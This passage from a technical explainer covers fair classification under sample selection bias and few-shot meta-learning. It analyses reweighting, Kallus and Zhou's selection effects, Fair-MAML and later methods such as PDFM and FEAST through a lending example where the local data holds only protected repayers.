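Equalized odds cannot break the tie, because the protected group's false positive rate is undefined. If software recorded that rate as zero, the other group's rate would also have to be zero. That group has defaulters with both strong and weak histories, so the model would have to reject everyone in it. Matching the true positive rates would then mean rejecting every protected repayer too.

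The five-file sample also lacks the comparison group, so there is no true positive rate to match for equal opportunity. The lender could take a target from elsewhere, such as 80%, and require the model to approve exactly four of the five borrowers. The model would then have to reject a borrower known to have repaid, with no evidence that it was also rejecting defaulters.

### Why no weight can fill an empty cell

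Inverse-probability weighting corrects for selection more generally. Each example counts in inverse proportion to the chance that someone like that would enter the sample. Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, write the weight as

w(x, a, y) = P(S=1) / P(S=1 | x, a, y),

where S=1 means that the person is in the sample. People with features x, group a and outcome y make up a share P(x, a, y) of the population. Their share of the sample is P(x, a, y) × P(S=1 | x, a, y) / P(S=1). Multiplying this by the weight gives P(x, a, y) again, so the average weighted loss in the sample matches the average loss in the population.

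The calculation requires every selection probability to be above zero. Suppose a region has 200 protected defaulters. If each has a 10% chance of entering the sample, about 20 appear, and each is weighted to represent ten people. If the chance is 1%, about two appear, each representing 100, and there is a 13% chance that none appear. The weights are still correct on average, but the results depend heavily on which people are sampled. Rateike and colleagues warn that small selection probabilities can make learning highly variable for this reason. If the chance is zero, the sample contains no protected defaulters to reweight.

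The lender would also need to know the selection probabilities. Du and Wu estimate them by comparing how often each combination of features and group occurs in the sample and in unlabelled data. This assumes that, among people with the same features and group, selection does not depend on the outcome. A sample that excludes every protected defaulter breaks that assumption. When there is no unlabelled data, they divide the sample into clusters, assume that everyone in a cluster had the same probability of selection, and train for the worst case within a range of possible probabilities. This protects against moderate errors in the weights, but it cannot supply the missing examples of protected defaulters.

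A related method called reweighing doesn't need selection probabilities. It gives each example the weight P(Y=y)P(A=a) / P(Y=y, A=a), calculated from the sample, to make group and outcome independent in the weighted data. In the earlier missing-cell sample, with 25 protected repayers, 300 other repayers and 200 other defaulters, each protected repayer gets a weight of 0.62, so the 25 count as about 15.5 people. Independence would also require protected defaulters with a total weight of about 9.5, but the sample has none, so the protected group's training data still contains only repayers. In a positive-only sample, every weight is 1, so reweighing changes nothing.

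### How fair classifiers perform as a cell shrinks

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, applied Blum and Stangl's model of bias to Adult, COMPAS, two banking data sets and synthetic data. They kept between 10% and 100% of the protected group's positive and negative examples, in 100 combinations, and separately mislabelled up to 90% of its positive examples. They left the test data unchanged.

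Many standard fair classifiers became much less accurate and less fair as the bias grew, and ordinary logistic regression was often fairer than they were. Reweighing, an adaptive version of it, and exponentiated gradient stayed stable. Exponentiated gradient enforces a fairness constraint by choosing at random among several trained models, and a version that always uses a single model was very unstable. Akpinar and colleagues had used the single-model version, which might partly explain their poor results with small samples. However, their main test gave similar results when they adjusted a trained model's thresholds instead.

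In these experiments, no cell was ever completely empty. Sharma and colleagues also prove a guarantee for reweighing when only a fraction β of one protected cell remains. The number of examples it requires is proportional to 1/β², so keeping 1% of the cell instead of 10% requires 100 times as much data, and no finite amount is enough if the cell is empty.

The guarantee is also loose. It allows the average loss to be as high as 16/α³ times the lowest possible loss, plus a sampling error, where α is the size ratio of the smallest cell to the largest in the full population. In the lender's region, with cells of 200 and 300 people, α is 2/3 and the factor is 54. If the loss is the share of wrong decisions, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative once the best classifier gets more than about 2% of decisions wrong. The experiments are therefore better evidence for reweighing than the theorem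 is.

### Unfairness that survives an adjustment

Blum and Stangl assume that a repayer's chance of entering the data does not depend on their credit history. Past lending decisions usually depend on it. As a result, a model can look fair on the recorded data but be unfair in the population, as in Kallus and Zhou's loan simulation. Coston and colleagues note that most fair classification methods have no way to handle data selected by past decisions.

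Suppose the protected group and another group each have 300 repayers, half with strong histories and half with weak ones. A past loan officer approved everyone with a strong history. Among repayers with weak histories, the officer approved half of the other group but only a fifth of the protected group. The records therefore contain 150 repayers with strong histories from each group, but 75 with weak histories from the other group and 30 from the protected group.

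A model that approves only applicants with strong histories has a true positive rate of 0.5 in both groups. In the records, however, its rate is 0.83 for the protected group and 0.67 for the other group, so it seems to favour protected applicants. To equalise the recorded rates, the lender might reject a fifth of the protected applicants with strong histories. This would lower the protected group's recorded rate to 0.67, but it would also lower its real rate to 0.4, making a fair model unfair to the group that the loan officer treated more harshly.

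Kallus and Zhou prove a general version of this result. For each group, let Δ be the true positive rate in the population minus the rate in the records. After an adjustment equalises the recorded rates, the gap that remains between two groups in the population is the difference between their Δs. Here it is −0.17 − (−0.27), or 0.1, in favour of the other group. They call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt", meaning that past decision-makers gave one group's less promising members more chances to prove themselves. In their simulation, equalising the recorded true positive rates at any value between 0.58 and 0.95 left the disadvantaged group worse off.

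Kallus and Zhou also studied New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police stopped about 600,000 people in 2011. Around 90% of those stops produced no evidence of a crime. They trained a model on stops for suspected weapon possession to predict whether a search would find nothing. They then adjusted the model so that, among people who had been stopped, it targeted the same share of innocent people in every racial group. Finally, they estimated what would happen if police used it on the city's whole population.

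| Innocent people wrongly targeted | After adjusting for equal opportunity | After adjusting for equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Every group, among people stopped | 11% | 14% |
| White, citywide | 11% | 15% |
| Black, citywide | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic, citywide | 15% | 19% |
| White Hispanic, citywide | 20% | 22% |
| Other, citywide | 16% | 17% |

Kallus and Zhou estimated the citywide figures by reweighting the stops to match each precinct's population and racial make-up. They assumed that, within each precinct and racial group, the people stopped resembled other residents in every other recorded feature, including officers' reasons for suspicion. This seems unlikely to be exactly true, so the direction of the disparities is more reliable than their size.

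The same kind of reweighting can correct the adjustment. A lender can use its unlabelled applicants to estimate how much more often past decisions selected some kinds of people than others, then equalise the weighted true positive rates. This works if selection depended only on recorded features and group. Kallus and Zhou show that no correction is needed if selection depended on group alone, because the recorded gap then equals the real one.

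Fairness measures can differ between the records and the population even when selection depends only on recorded information. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) explains that an ideal model trained on selected people still predicts correctly for everyone else if selection is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same inputs. Its average performance can still differ between the selected people and the population, overall and within each group, because the mix of people differs.

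In a positive-only sample, selection depends on the outcome itself, so the predictions are wrong too.

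## Fair-MAML: learning from related tasks how to adapt fairly

When the training data has no examples for some combination of group and label, constraints and weights cannot supply them, but data from related tasks might. For example, a lender that already operates in thirty regions can use its records of what happened to applicants there to find a starting model that works well after a little training on data from a new region. Slack and colleagues built Fair-MAML on this idea and tried it on five positive examples from a protected group.

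### Training a model to be easy to fine-tune

Ordinary pre-training fits parameters to the pooled data from all the earlier tasks. Meta-learning uses whole tasks, such as regions, as training examples to find a way of learning that does well on a new task after adaptation. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, a version that works with any model trained by gradient descent. Each round of training has three steps.

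1. Draw several tasks. For each task i, take K examples and make a trial update from the current parameters: θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ). This is the inner update.
2. Take fresh examples from the same task and measure the loss of the updated model on them, Lᵢ(θᵢ′).
3. Change the original parameters to lower the sum of those losses: θ ← θ − β∇ΣLᵢ(θᵢ′). This is the outer update.

The third step takes the gradient with respect to θ, the parameters before the trial update. The algorithm therefore has to differentiate through that update, which requires second derivatives. It then discards the trial updates and starts another round from the new θ.

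Finn and colleagues illustrated MAML with sine waves. Each task was to learn a wave with its own height and phase from a few points. A network pre-trained on all the waves had received contradictory outputs for the same inputs, and it could not fit a new wave from five points. A network trained with MAML fit the new wave, and even when all the points lay in one half of the input range, it predicted the shape of the other half, because every earlier task had been a wave.

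### How repayers can reveal something about defaulters

The lender similarly wants to see one part of a region and infer the rest. Suppose earlier regions came in two kinds. In high-score regions, repayers have credit scores of 0.7 and defaulters have scores of 0.5. In low-score regions, repayers have scores of 0.5 and defaulters have scores of 0.3. Someone with a score of 0.5 would default in a high-score region but repay in a low-score one, so no single threshold works for both.

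Suppose the model's logit is 10h + b, where h is the credit score, and fine-tuning changes only b, in one step of size 3 on five local repayers. The table compares two starting models.

| Starting model | Threshold before the step | After the step, high-score region | After the step, low-score region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained on both kinds of region | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Chosen to suit one step on repayers | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

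The pre-trained model ends up approving the defaulters in high-score regions. The second model starts by rejecting everyone, and after one step it classifies everyone correctly in both kinds of region. Its initial strictness offsets the push toward approval from positive labels. That push is larger where repayers have lower scores, because the model was further from approving them, so the threshold falls further in those regions, as it should. A third step, however, would make the model approve the defaulters in high-score regions.

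The five files show only which kind of region this is. The method learns from the earlier regions that defaulters score 0.2 below repayers, and it fails if the new region breaks that pattern. It also cannot distinguish between regions that produce the same files, like the two in the earlier example with strong and weak credit histories, so it can only favour whichever kind was more common in the past.

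### What Fair-MAML adds

Fair-MAML adds a fairness regulariser R, with strength γ, to the loss in both updates:

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇[Lᵢ(θ) + γRᵢ(θ)]

θ ← θ − β∇Σ[Lᵢ(θᵢ′) + γRᵢ(θᵢ′)].

The outer update uses K new examples from each task. The goal, which Slack and colleagues call "K-shot fairness", is to quickly train a model that is both accurate and fair using K examples from a new task, while letting the user choose the balance through γ.

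They propose two regularisers. With p(x) for the model's predicted probability of the positive outcome, these are:

R_dp = 1 − the average of p(x) over protected examples

R_eop = 1 − the average of p(x) over protected examples whose true outcome is positive.

The first is meant to promote demographic parity and the second equal opportunity. Both are quick to calculate, which matters because MAML needs second derivatives. Slack and colleagues say openly that both also reflect a value judgement. They want to raise the protected group's rate of positive outcomes without changing the other group's rate. In predicting recidivism, this means labelling fewer black defendants high risk rather than labelling more of the other defendants high risk.

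However, neither formula measures a gap, because neither includes the other group's rate. In the lending example, the source model approves 44% of protected applicants and 60% of the others. If each decision counts as a probability of 0 or 1, R_dp is 0.56. It falls to 0.40 when the protected group's approval rate reaches the others' 60%, and keeps falling until the model approves every protected applicant. Only the prediction loss can stop that rate from rising. The formulas also don't hold the other group's rate steady, since changing a shared parameter such as the intercept affects everyone.

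### The test with five positive examples

Slack and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with two features. They sampled points from two overlapping Gaussian distributions (bell-shaped clouds), one centred at (2, 2) and the other at (−2, −2). To create 100 training tasks, they drew random lines through the origin, with slopes between −5 and 5, and labelled the points above each line positive. They then assigned points to the protected group using a formula with a setting that controlled how closely group and outcome were related.

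The network had two hidden layers of 20 units. Fair-MAML trained it for 5,000 rounds on batches of 32 tasks, with five examples per task and one inner step of size 0.3. Slack and colleagues gave a second network of the same design ordinary pre-training on the same amount of data. They tried four step sizes for fine-tuning it, and 0.3 gave the best trade-off. They used the demographic-parity regulariser with γ set to 10 or to 0, which turns Fair-MAML into plain MAML.

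In the new task, every point in one cloud was positive and every point in the other was negative, so no straight line could separate the outcomes cleanly. Each network took one gradient step on five positive examples from the protected group. Slack and colleagues report that Fair-MAML then did well on accuracy and fairness, while the pre-trained network failed. They conclude that Fair-MAML had learned more useful internal features.

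The evidence consists of example plots from several random draws, showing the areas each model labels positive, with no average accuracy or fairness score. In one example the pre-trained network did give a reasonable answer, which Slack and colleagues attribute to that task coming from the training distribution.

The new task was also more like the training tasks than it sounds. Slack and colleagues write that positive points could not fall below y = 0 during training, but under their labelling rule they could. With a slope of 5, for example, the point (−1, −2) lies above the line. A line through the origin with a slope of about −0.46, well within the training range, would classify about 87% of the new task correctly if the two clouds were equally common. Even the best single rule for the pooled training tasks, which is roughly to label every point above the horizontal axis positive, would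 get about 85% right. A pre-trained network that had learned this rule would have done well before fine-tuning, so the network's failure may be due more to the fine-tuning step on five positive labels than to its features. Testing the network without that step would have shown whether this was so, but the published comparison covers only fine-tuned networks.

### What the penalty does when every label is positive

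In a positive-only sample, every example is both protected and positive, so the two regularisers are identical. For one example with predicted probability p, the combined loss is −log p + γ(1 − p). Its gradient with respect to the logit is

−(1 − p) − γp(1 − p) = −(1 − p)(1 + γp).

The plain loss gives −(1 − p). Both are negative for every p below 1, so the penalty strengthens the labels' push toward accepting everyone.

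In the earlier worked example, the source model gave each of five borrowers a 0.55 probability of repaying. Adding the penalty with γ = 10 makes the push on each borrower 6.5 times as strong. One step of size 0.3 then lowers the credit score a protected applicant needs from 0.53 to 0.20, and the score other applicants need from 0.43 to 0.12. For the protected defaulter with a credit score of 0.5, the predicted probability of repaying rises from 0.475 to 0.74, compared with 0.519 after the step without the penalty.

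The penalty also changes which examples affect training most. With γ = 10, training pushes hardest on people the model gives a 0.45 probability of acceptance. It pushes less on those the model was nearly certain to reject, even though they are its worst mistakes.

Adding defaulters to the sample would not necessarily restrain R_dp. If everyone in the sample is protected, the gradient for a defaulter is p(1 − γ(1 − p)). With γ = 10, this is negative whenever p is below 0.9, so training raises the defaulter's predicted probability of repayment. R_eop avoids this problem because it leaves defaulters out, so only the ordinary loss acts on their scores, and it pushes them down.

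### The starting point has to match the skew

Fine-tuning on a positive-only sample pushes the model in one direction, so any fairness in the result must come from the meta-learned starting point. That point depends on the samples used for the trial updates. In the example with two kinds of region, the strict start works only if the local files are all from repayers. If half were from defaulters, the threshold in low-score regions would fall only to 0.61, and the model would reject every repayer there. Conversely, if the start is suited to mixed samples, fine-tuning on repayers alone can lower the threshold too far.

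Slack and colleagues say they sampled five examples from each training task, and do not mention skewing the selection. If the examples were drawn at random and half the points were positive, only about 3% of the samples would have been entirely positive, and even fewer would have contained only positive examples from the protected group. The network would then rarely have trained on the kind of sample used in the test.

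*Few-Shot One-Class Classification via Meta-Learning* (Frikha, Krompaß and colleagues, 2020) studies how much this matters. The task is to detect anomalies after seeing only a few normal examples, so the adaptation set has one label, like the lender's. The paper's method, OC-MAML, changes only the sampling during meta-training. The inner update uses only normal examples, while the outer update uses equal numbers of normal and anomalous ones.

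Their explanation rests on an approximation to the outer gradient. Write g₁ for the gradient on the trial examples and g₂ for the gradient on the fresh ones. For small steps, the outer gradient is roughly

g₂ − α∇(g₁·g₂),

where g₁·g₂ is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. Following it lowers the loss on the fresh examples and also brings the two gradients closer together. If both sets are balanced, the result is a starting point from which a balanced sample improves the model. If the trial examples all have one label, the result is a starting point from which a one-label sample improves predictions for both labels.

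The table gives accuracy on new tasks after adaptation to ten normal examples. Half of the test cases were anomalous, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | MiniImageNet (photographs) | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Sawtooth (artificial time series) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained network, fine-tuned | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.3% | 50.0% |
| MAML | 65.5% | 96.3% | 92.2% | 86.0% |
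| OC-MAML | 76.2% | 97.6% | 95.1% | 95.7% |
| OC-MAML without the full second derivatives | 66.1% | 87.5% | 91.8% | 73.2% |

This is the best support for Slack and colleagues' claim. Conventional fine-tuning on one label did no better than guessing, while MAML did much better, even though its meta-training had used both labels. Matching the skew during meta-training, as OC-MAML does, helped further on every data set. On the time series, the average cosine similarity between the one-label and balanced gradients rose from 0.01 with MAML to 0.92 with OC-MAML. A similarity of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

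The last row of the table means that a lender that meta-trained on samples of repayers would need to calculate second derivatives, which slows training. Finn and colleagues had found that leaving them out hardly changed the results in image recognition, where the samples were balanced. Frikha and colleagues show mathematically that without them, training no longer aligns the gradients when the inner and outer samples have different mixtures of labels.

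Holly, Bierweiler and colleagues (2025), in *One-Class Domain Adaptation via Meta-Learning*, tested the same sampling with more than two classes. In one experiment, a network had to recognise all ten digits in a new combination of background colour, rotation and size after seeing examples of only one digit. With three examples, ordinary MAML averaged 38.4% accuracy and MAML with matched sampling averaged 88.4%. A standard model with no adaptation scored 13.5%. Here too, one class can provide information about the others, because a rotated 3 on a red background shows the rotation and background colour that every other digit in that setting will have.

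Their second experiment used vibration readings from industrial pumps standing on steel or concrete. The models adapted to two readings from normal operation and then had to identify faults. Matched sampling gave 92.8% accuracy on average, compared with 84.3% for ordinary MAML and 82.2% for a standard model without adaptation. In four of the eight transfers, ordinary MAML did worse than the unadapted model. A lender that ignored the skew during meta-training could therefore do better by using its source model without adapting it.

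Neither study measures fairness or divides its data into groups. In a lending version, each earlier region would supply five protected repayers for the inner update and a fresh sample from all four cells for the outer update. The inner update could use the prediction loss alone, while the outer loss could also penalise the actual gap between the groups, because its sample would include both. None of these papers tested this design, which would also need earlier regions with complete records, including outcomes for people an ordinary lender would have refused.

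### Results on crime data

Slack and colleagues tested Fair-MAML on real data from the Communities and Crime data set, treating each US state as a task. They kept the 30 states with at least 20 communities, trained on 25 of them and tested on the other five. In each test state, the model took one gradient step on ten randomly chosen communities and then made predictions for the rest. Half the communities in a state had the positive label, so ten random ones would all be positive only about once in a thousand draws. The experiment therefore tests adaptation to small samples, but provides little evidence about adaptation to samples with only one label.

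On average over three runs, Fair-MAML gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than a pre-trained network with the same penalty. It also did better than LAFTR, which removes group information from a model's features. LAFTR gave no useful results with ten communities, because it trains a new classifier from scratch on the local data. It needed 30 communities and 100 passes through them to give reasonable results. With 50 communities, it roughly matched Fair-MAML, doing better on equal opportunity and worse on demographic parity.

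These results are harder to interpret because the positive label appears to mean high crime. If so, both regularisers raise predicted crime in communities with large African-American populations. That might narrow a gap, but it gives the protected group less favourable predictions.

Other researchers have since compared their own methods with Fair-MAML. *Fair Few-shot Learning with Auxiliary Sets* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used census incomes (Adult), the same crime data, and records of a bank's marketing campaign, with marital status as the protected attribute. The models adapted to five examples of each outcome. The table shows the demographic parity gap, measured as the difference between the two groups' average scores.

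| Method | Adult | Crime | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.473 | 0.558 | 0.214 |
| MAML, protected attribute removed | 0.447 | 0.359 | 0.214 |
| Pre-trained network with a fairness penalty | 0.365 | 0.390 | 0.248 |
| Fair-MAML, demographic parity | 0.313 | 0.385 | 0.238 |
| Fair-MAML, equal opportunity | 0.430 | 0.352 | 0.289 |

On the crime data, both versions of Fair-MAML were much fairer than plain MAML. But the demographic-parity version barely differed from the pre-trained network, and deleting the protected attribute worked about as well as either version. Accuracy was between 71% and 75% for all five methods. On the census data, Fair-MAML had a clearer advantage over pre-training, and the demographic-parity version had the smallest fairness gap of the five methods. On the bank data, both versions had larger gaps than plain MAML.

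Shelke, Sneh and colleagues (2025) obtained worse results in *Fairness-Aware Few-Shot Learning for Audio-Visual Stress Detection*. They trained models to detect stress from recordings of people speaking, and compared true positive rates for women and men. The gap between these rates was larger for Fair-MAML than for plain MAML in all nine combinations of data set and sample size. With the smallest samples from the researchers' own recordings, for example, the gap was 0.195 for Fair-MAML and 0.129 for MAML.

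The nine results are weaker evidence than they look. The data sets contain between 53 and 128 people, and the smallest has only 13 women, so the gaps varied a lot between runs. Shelke and colleagues also tried γ only up to 1, while Slack and colleagues had found that equal opportunity needed larger values and had tried up to 40. Still, a regulariser that does not account for one group's rate could plausibly widen a gap by overshooting.

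The two re-runs adapted the models to samples with both outcomes. Neither repeated the test with five positive examples, so the original pictures are still the only direct evidence for that case.

Slack and colleagues point out that they tested Fair-MAML with many related training tasks, whereas a practitioner may have only a few. The artificial experiment had 100 tasks and the crime experiment had 25. The method depends on learning which patterns hold across tasks and which are local, and a lender with records from two or three regions could not learn this.

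### Fairness Warnings

The same paper proposes Fairness Warnings, a method for identifying differences between places that might make a model unfair. It takes a trained model and a data set, and creates thousands of altered copies of the data by shifting the averages of the features. It records whether the model meets a chosen fairness standard on each copy, then fits a simple points-based rule that uses the shifts to predict when the model will fail to meet the standard.

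For a model predicting rearrest in the COMPAS data, the rule for demographic parity used only two features. It added 20 points for each one-unit rise in the average number of prior offences and subtracted 2 for each extra year of average age. A total below −1 triggered a warning, so a population one year older on average would trigger one if prior offences stayed the same. This sensitivity is unsurprising, because the model's demographic parity ratio was 81%, just above the standard of 80%. The rule was correct for 88% of the altered data sets held back for testing.

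Slack and colleagues also applied the method to a Fair-MAML model for one state in the crime data. After fine-tuning, the model had a demographic parity ratio of 87% and an accuracy of 69%. It failed the four-fifths standard on almost half of the altered copies, and the rule correctly predicted whether it would pass or fail 71% of the time. Under that rule, an average increase of 29 police officers per community would trigger a warning if nothing else changed. A second Fair-MAML model, trained for equal opportunity, met a looser standard of 60% on 62% of the copies. For this model the rule was right 68% of the time, compared with about 62% for always predicting success.

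A warning indicates only a risk. Populations can differ even when their averages match, and Slack and colleagues advise using the method only to reject a model, never to certify one. The lender could build the rule from an earlier region's records, but applying it would require averages for all applicants in the new region, which the five files cannot provide.

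## Later few-shot methods and what their support sets must contain

Fair-MAML's two regularisers raise the protected group's scores without comparing them with the other group's. Most later methods penalise the difference between the groups, which removes the built-in tendency to accept everyone. But they can calculate that difference only if the support set includes both groups, and some also need both outcomes.

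### Limiting the covariance between group and score

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Meta-Learning For Few-Shot Classification*, add a constraint to MAML's inner update. For a support set of h examples, they require

|(1/h) Σ(sᵢ − s̄)d(xᵢ)| ≤ c.

Here sᵢ is 1 or 0 depending on the person's group, s̄ is the average of sᵢ, d(xᵢ) is the person's score, measured as distance from the model's decision boundary, and c is a small tolerance. The left-hand side is the absolute covariance between group and score. It is zero when both groups have the same average score, so the constraint approximates demographic parity and does not use the labels.

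If a share r of the support set belongs to one group and the groups' average scores differ by D, the covariance is r(1 − r)D. A tolerance of 0.02 therefore allows a gap of 0.08 when the groups are equally large, and 0.22 when one group makes up a tenth of the examples. When only one group is present, the covariance is always zero, so the lender's five files would satisfy the constraint and adaptation would be the same as ordinary fine-tuning. The outer update would not add a fairness penalty either, because it uses only the prediction loss.

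The constraint can mislead in a missing-cell sample. The earlier sample had 25 protected repayers, 300 other repayers and 200 other defaulters. If a model scores every repayer 0.8 and every defaulter 0.3, the average in this sample is 0.8 for protected borrowers and 0.6 for the others, although the groups' averages are equal among all applicants. Closing this gap would mean lowering the scores of protected people who repaid, which counteracts the shortcut of approving everyone in the group but goes too far. A loose tolerance would allow the gap, because with so few protected borrowers the covariance is only 0.009.

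The experiments used handwritten characters (Omniglot) and photographs (mini-ImageNet), with "protected" status assigned to images at random, at a different rate for each class. The table shows results for five classes with five examples each. Matching Networks and Prototypical Networks classify an image by comparing it with the labelled examples.

| Method | Omniglot: accuracy, covariance | Mini-ImageNet: accuracy, covariance |
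|---|---|---|
| MAML | 98.1%, 0.59 | 61.1%, 0.89 |
| MAML with constraint | 92.2%, 0.19 | 54.5%, 0.58 |
| Matching Networks | 98.6%, 0.45 | 60.9%, 0.13 |
| Matching Networks with constraint | 98.0%, 0.15 | 56.5%, 0.07 |
| Prototypical Networks | 99.1%, 0.44 | 64.2%, 0.14 |
| Prototypical Networks with constraint | 94.3%, 0.10 | 59.9%, 0.06 |

These numbers are weak evidence of fair decisions. With several classes there is no single decision boundary, so Zhao and colleagues replace the distance with the probability of the model's top class, which measures confidence. A lending model that rejected every protected applicant and approved everyone else, always with 90% confidence, would have a covariance of zero. The published values must also be on a different scale, because the covariance between a 0/1 variable and a probability cannot exceed 0.25. The unconstrained models also received the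 protected attribute as an input, while the constrained models' prediction loss left it out, which may explain part of the improvement.

### Letting each task set the strength of its penalty

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Primal-Dual Subgradient Approach for Fair Meta Learning*, keep the covariance but stop using one penalty strength for every task. Their method, PDFM, minimises the prediction loss plus μ(|covariance| − c), and updates the strength μ as it goes:

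μ ← max(0, μ + α(|covariance| − c)).

The penalty grows while a task violates the constraint and shrinks once it satisfies it. Meta-learning sets the starting values of both the model and μ, and the outer update also penalises unfairness on fresh examples. With five files from one group, the covariance is again zero, so μ falls by αc at every step, just as it would for a perfectly fair model.

PDFM's tests split the census incomes (Adult) by country, the crime data by state and the bank marketing records by date. Each model adapted to five examples of each label. The gap is the difference between groups in the share that the model labelled positive.

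| Method | Adult: accuracy, gap | Crime: accuracy, gap | Bank: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 82.1%, 0.227 | 98.4%, 0.450 | 61.1%, 0.122 |
| Fair-MAML, demographic parity | 82.8%, 0.159 | 95.1%, 0.442 | 59.3%, 0.081 |
| Covariance, one strength for all tasks | 59.7%, 0.146 | 77.2%, 0.358 | 56.2%, 0.057 |
| PDFM | 78.2%, 0.026 | 79.0%, 0.200 | 55.9%, 0.026 |

PDFM had the smallest gap on all three data sets. Its accuracy was about four points lower than MAML's on Adult and 19 points lower on the crime data. Part of PDFM's fairness advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues ran the same methods on the same data sets. On the crime data, the gap in average scores was 0.402 for PDFM and 0.385 for Fair-MAML. MAML's accuracy on that data was 71.8% in their tests and 98.4% in the earlier ones, so the two papers' set-ups must differ in some important way.

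### Borrowing examples from an earlier task

Wang and colleagues recognise that a support set may contain very few members of a group, or none, and that the usual constraints then stop working. Their own method, FEAST, adds an auxiliary set of examples from an earlier task. It adapts the model by minimising

L(S) + γ[L(A) + L_MI],

where S is the support set and A the auxiliary set. L is the prediction loss plus a fairness penalty, and L_MI links the two sets. A weight γ of about 0.5 generally gave the fairest results.

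The lender's auxiliary set could include defaulters from another region. Suppose half of the auxiliary examples defaulted and, for simplicity, the model gives everyone the same probability of repaying. The five local files push that probability towards 1, and the auxiliary examples push it towards 0.5. With γ = 0.5, the combined prediction loss is lowest at (1 + 0.25)/1.5, or 0.83. The auxiliary set therefore stops the scores from rising indefinitely, but 0.83 is still well above the true repayment rate of 0.6.

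The linking term is less helpful. For each borrowed person, it compares the model's internal representation with those of local examples from the same group. If that group is absent locally, the sum has no terms, so nothing connects the borrowed people to the new task. Within a group, local examples get more weight if the model rates them as likely to have the borrowed person's label, but the weights always add up to 1. The five repayers therefore get the same total weight whether the borrowed person defaulted or repaid. If all five have similar scores, the term is lowest when their representations are as close to those of borrowed defaulters as to those of borrowed repayers, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

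To choose the auxiliary set, FEAST stores earlier support sets with the gradients of their fairness-adjusted losses, uses a small network to predict the gradient for the new task, and picks the stored set whose gradient is closest to the prediction. Wang and colleagues added the prediction step because an unbalanced support set may give a gradient that points in the wrong direction. But they train the network to predict the gradient computed on that same support set, so a skewed set also skews the training target.

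The next table gives equalized-odds gaps from their tests with five examples of each label. Each is the sum of the gap in average scores among positives and the gap among negatives, so the maximum is 2.

| Method | Adult: accuracy, gap | Crime: accuracy, gap | Bank: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 80.1%, 0.706 | 71.8%, 0.952 | 60.3%, 0.573 |
| Fair-MAML, demographic parity | 81.4%, 0.502 | 74.1%, 0.722 | 58.6%, 0.614 |
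| PDFM | 81.5%, 0.461 | 72.2%, 0.784 | 58.9%, 0.585 |
| FEAST | 82.0%, 0.355 | 73.9%, 0.309 | 58.3%, 0.524 |

FEAST was much fairer on the crime data without losing accuracy, and slightly fairer on the bank data. Choosing the auxiliary set at random or dropping the linking term made the results less fair. Enlarging the auxiliary set helped only up to a point. Every support set had both labels, however, so these tests do not show whether borrowing from an auxiliary set can make up for a missing label.

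### When borrowed defaulters mislead

Defaulters borrowed from the earlier region help only if features relate to default in the new region as they did in the earlier one. The table compares two possible versions of the new region. In both, 300 of the 500 protected applicants would repay, and 60% of those 300 have strong credit histories. In the earlier region, 20% of protected defaulters had strong credit histories.

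| Protected applicants in the new region | Relation shared | Relation not shared |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters with strong histories | 20% | 80% |
| Repayment rate, strong histories | 82% | 53% |
| Repayment rate, weak histories | 43% | 75% |
| Accuracy of approving only strong histories | 68% | 44% |
| Accuracy of approving everyone | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate of approving only strong histories | 0.2 | 0.8 |

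If the lender combines its local repayers with the borrowed defaulters and knows the repayment rate, it will approve only applicants with strong histories. This rule is better than approving everyone when the relation between history and repayment is shared, but worse if, for example, a factory closure has left many people with strong histories unable to pay.

The fairness estimate fails in the same way. Suppose the other group's false positive rate is 0.3, and the protected group's rate is 0.2 when estimated from the borrowed defaulters but is actually 0.8. An equalized-odds penalty would then push the model to approve more defaulters from the protected group, which would widen the real gap.

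Choosing a similar earlier region cannot rule this out, because the five files are equally likely in both versions. Matching on repayers helps only if regions with similar repayers also tend to have similar defaulters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an auxiliary set from a task with the opposite direction could make fairness worse.

Even when the relation is shared, the repayment rate matters. If 90% of protected applicants would repay, those with weak histories would repay 82% of the time, and rejecting them would be a mistake. An auxiliary set with equal numbers of repayers and defaulters does not contain the group's repayment rate.

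Tasks can also differ in how closely group and outcome are related. *FEED* (2024), a meta-learning method for unfamiliar settings, illustrates this with red, green and blue digits on black or white backgrounds. The background colour represents the protected attribute, and the demographic parity of the data varies with the colour of the digits.

### Equalized odds with two to ten examples

FairM2S, Shelke and colleagues' method for detecting stress from audio and video, needs the most complete support set. During adaptation, it adds an equalized-odds penalty to the prediction loss. The penalty compares the model's average score for stressed women with its average for stressed men, and does the same for unstressed women and men. Each average is divided by the number of people in that group, so if the support set lacks any of the four groups, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero.

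Another term requires the average score of stressed people to exceed that of unstressed people by a set margin, so it also needs both labels. The outer update uses a separate gradient for each sex and removes the part of the update that lies along the difference between those gradients. A second network learns to weaken changes that increase bias.

Shelke and colleagues do not say what happens when a cell is empty, although some cells must have been empty in their experiments. With one example of each label, the support set contains two people, so at least two cells are always empty. Their recordings include 21 stressed women, 45 stressed men, 13 unstressed women and 49 unstressed men. If they had drawn support sets at random from these people, at least one cell would have been empty in 67% of sets with three examples of each label, and in 39% of sets with five.

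The choice of rule would matter. If the software skipped the undefined comparison, a positive-only sample would receive no fairness correction. If it replaced the missing averages with zero, the penalty would be half the protected group's average score times its weight γ. The gradient for an example with predicted probability p would then be

−(1 − p)(1 − γp/2).

When γ is 1, the largest value used in the experiments, this weakens the labels' upward push by up to half but never reverses it. The same arbitrary zero strengthens the push in Mao and colleagues' penalty.

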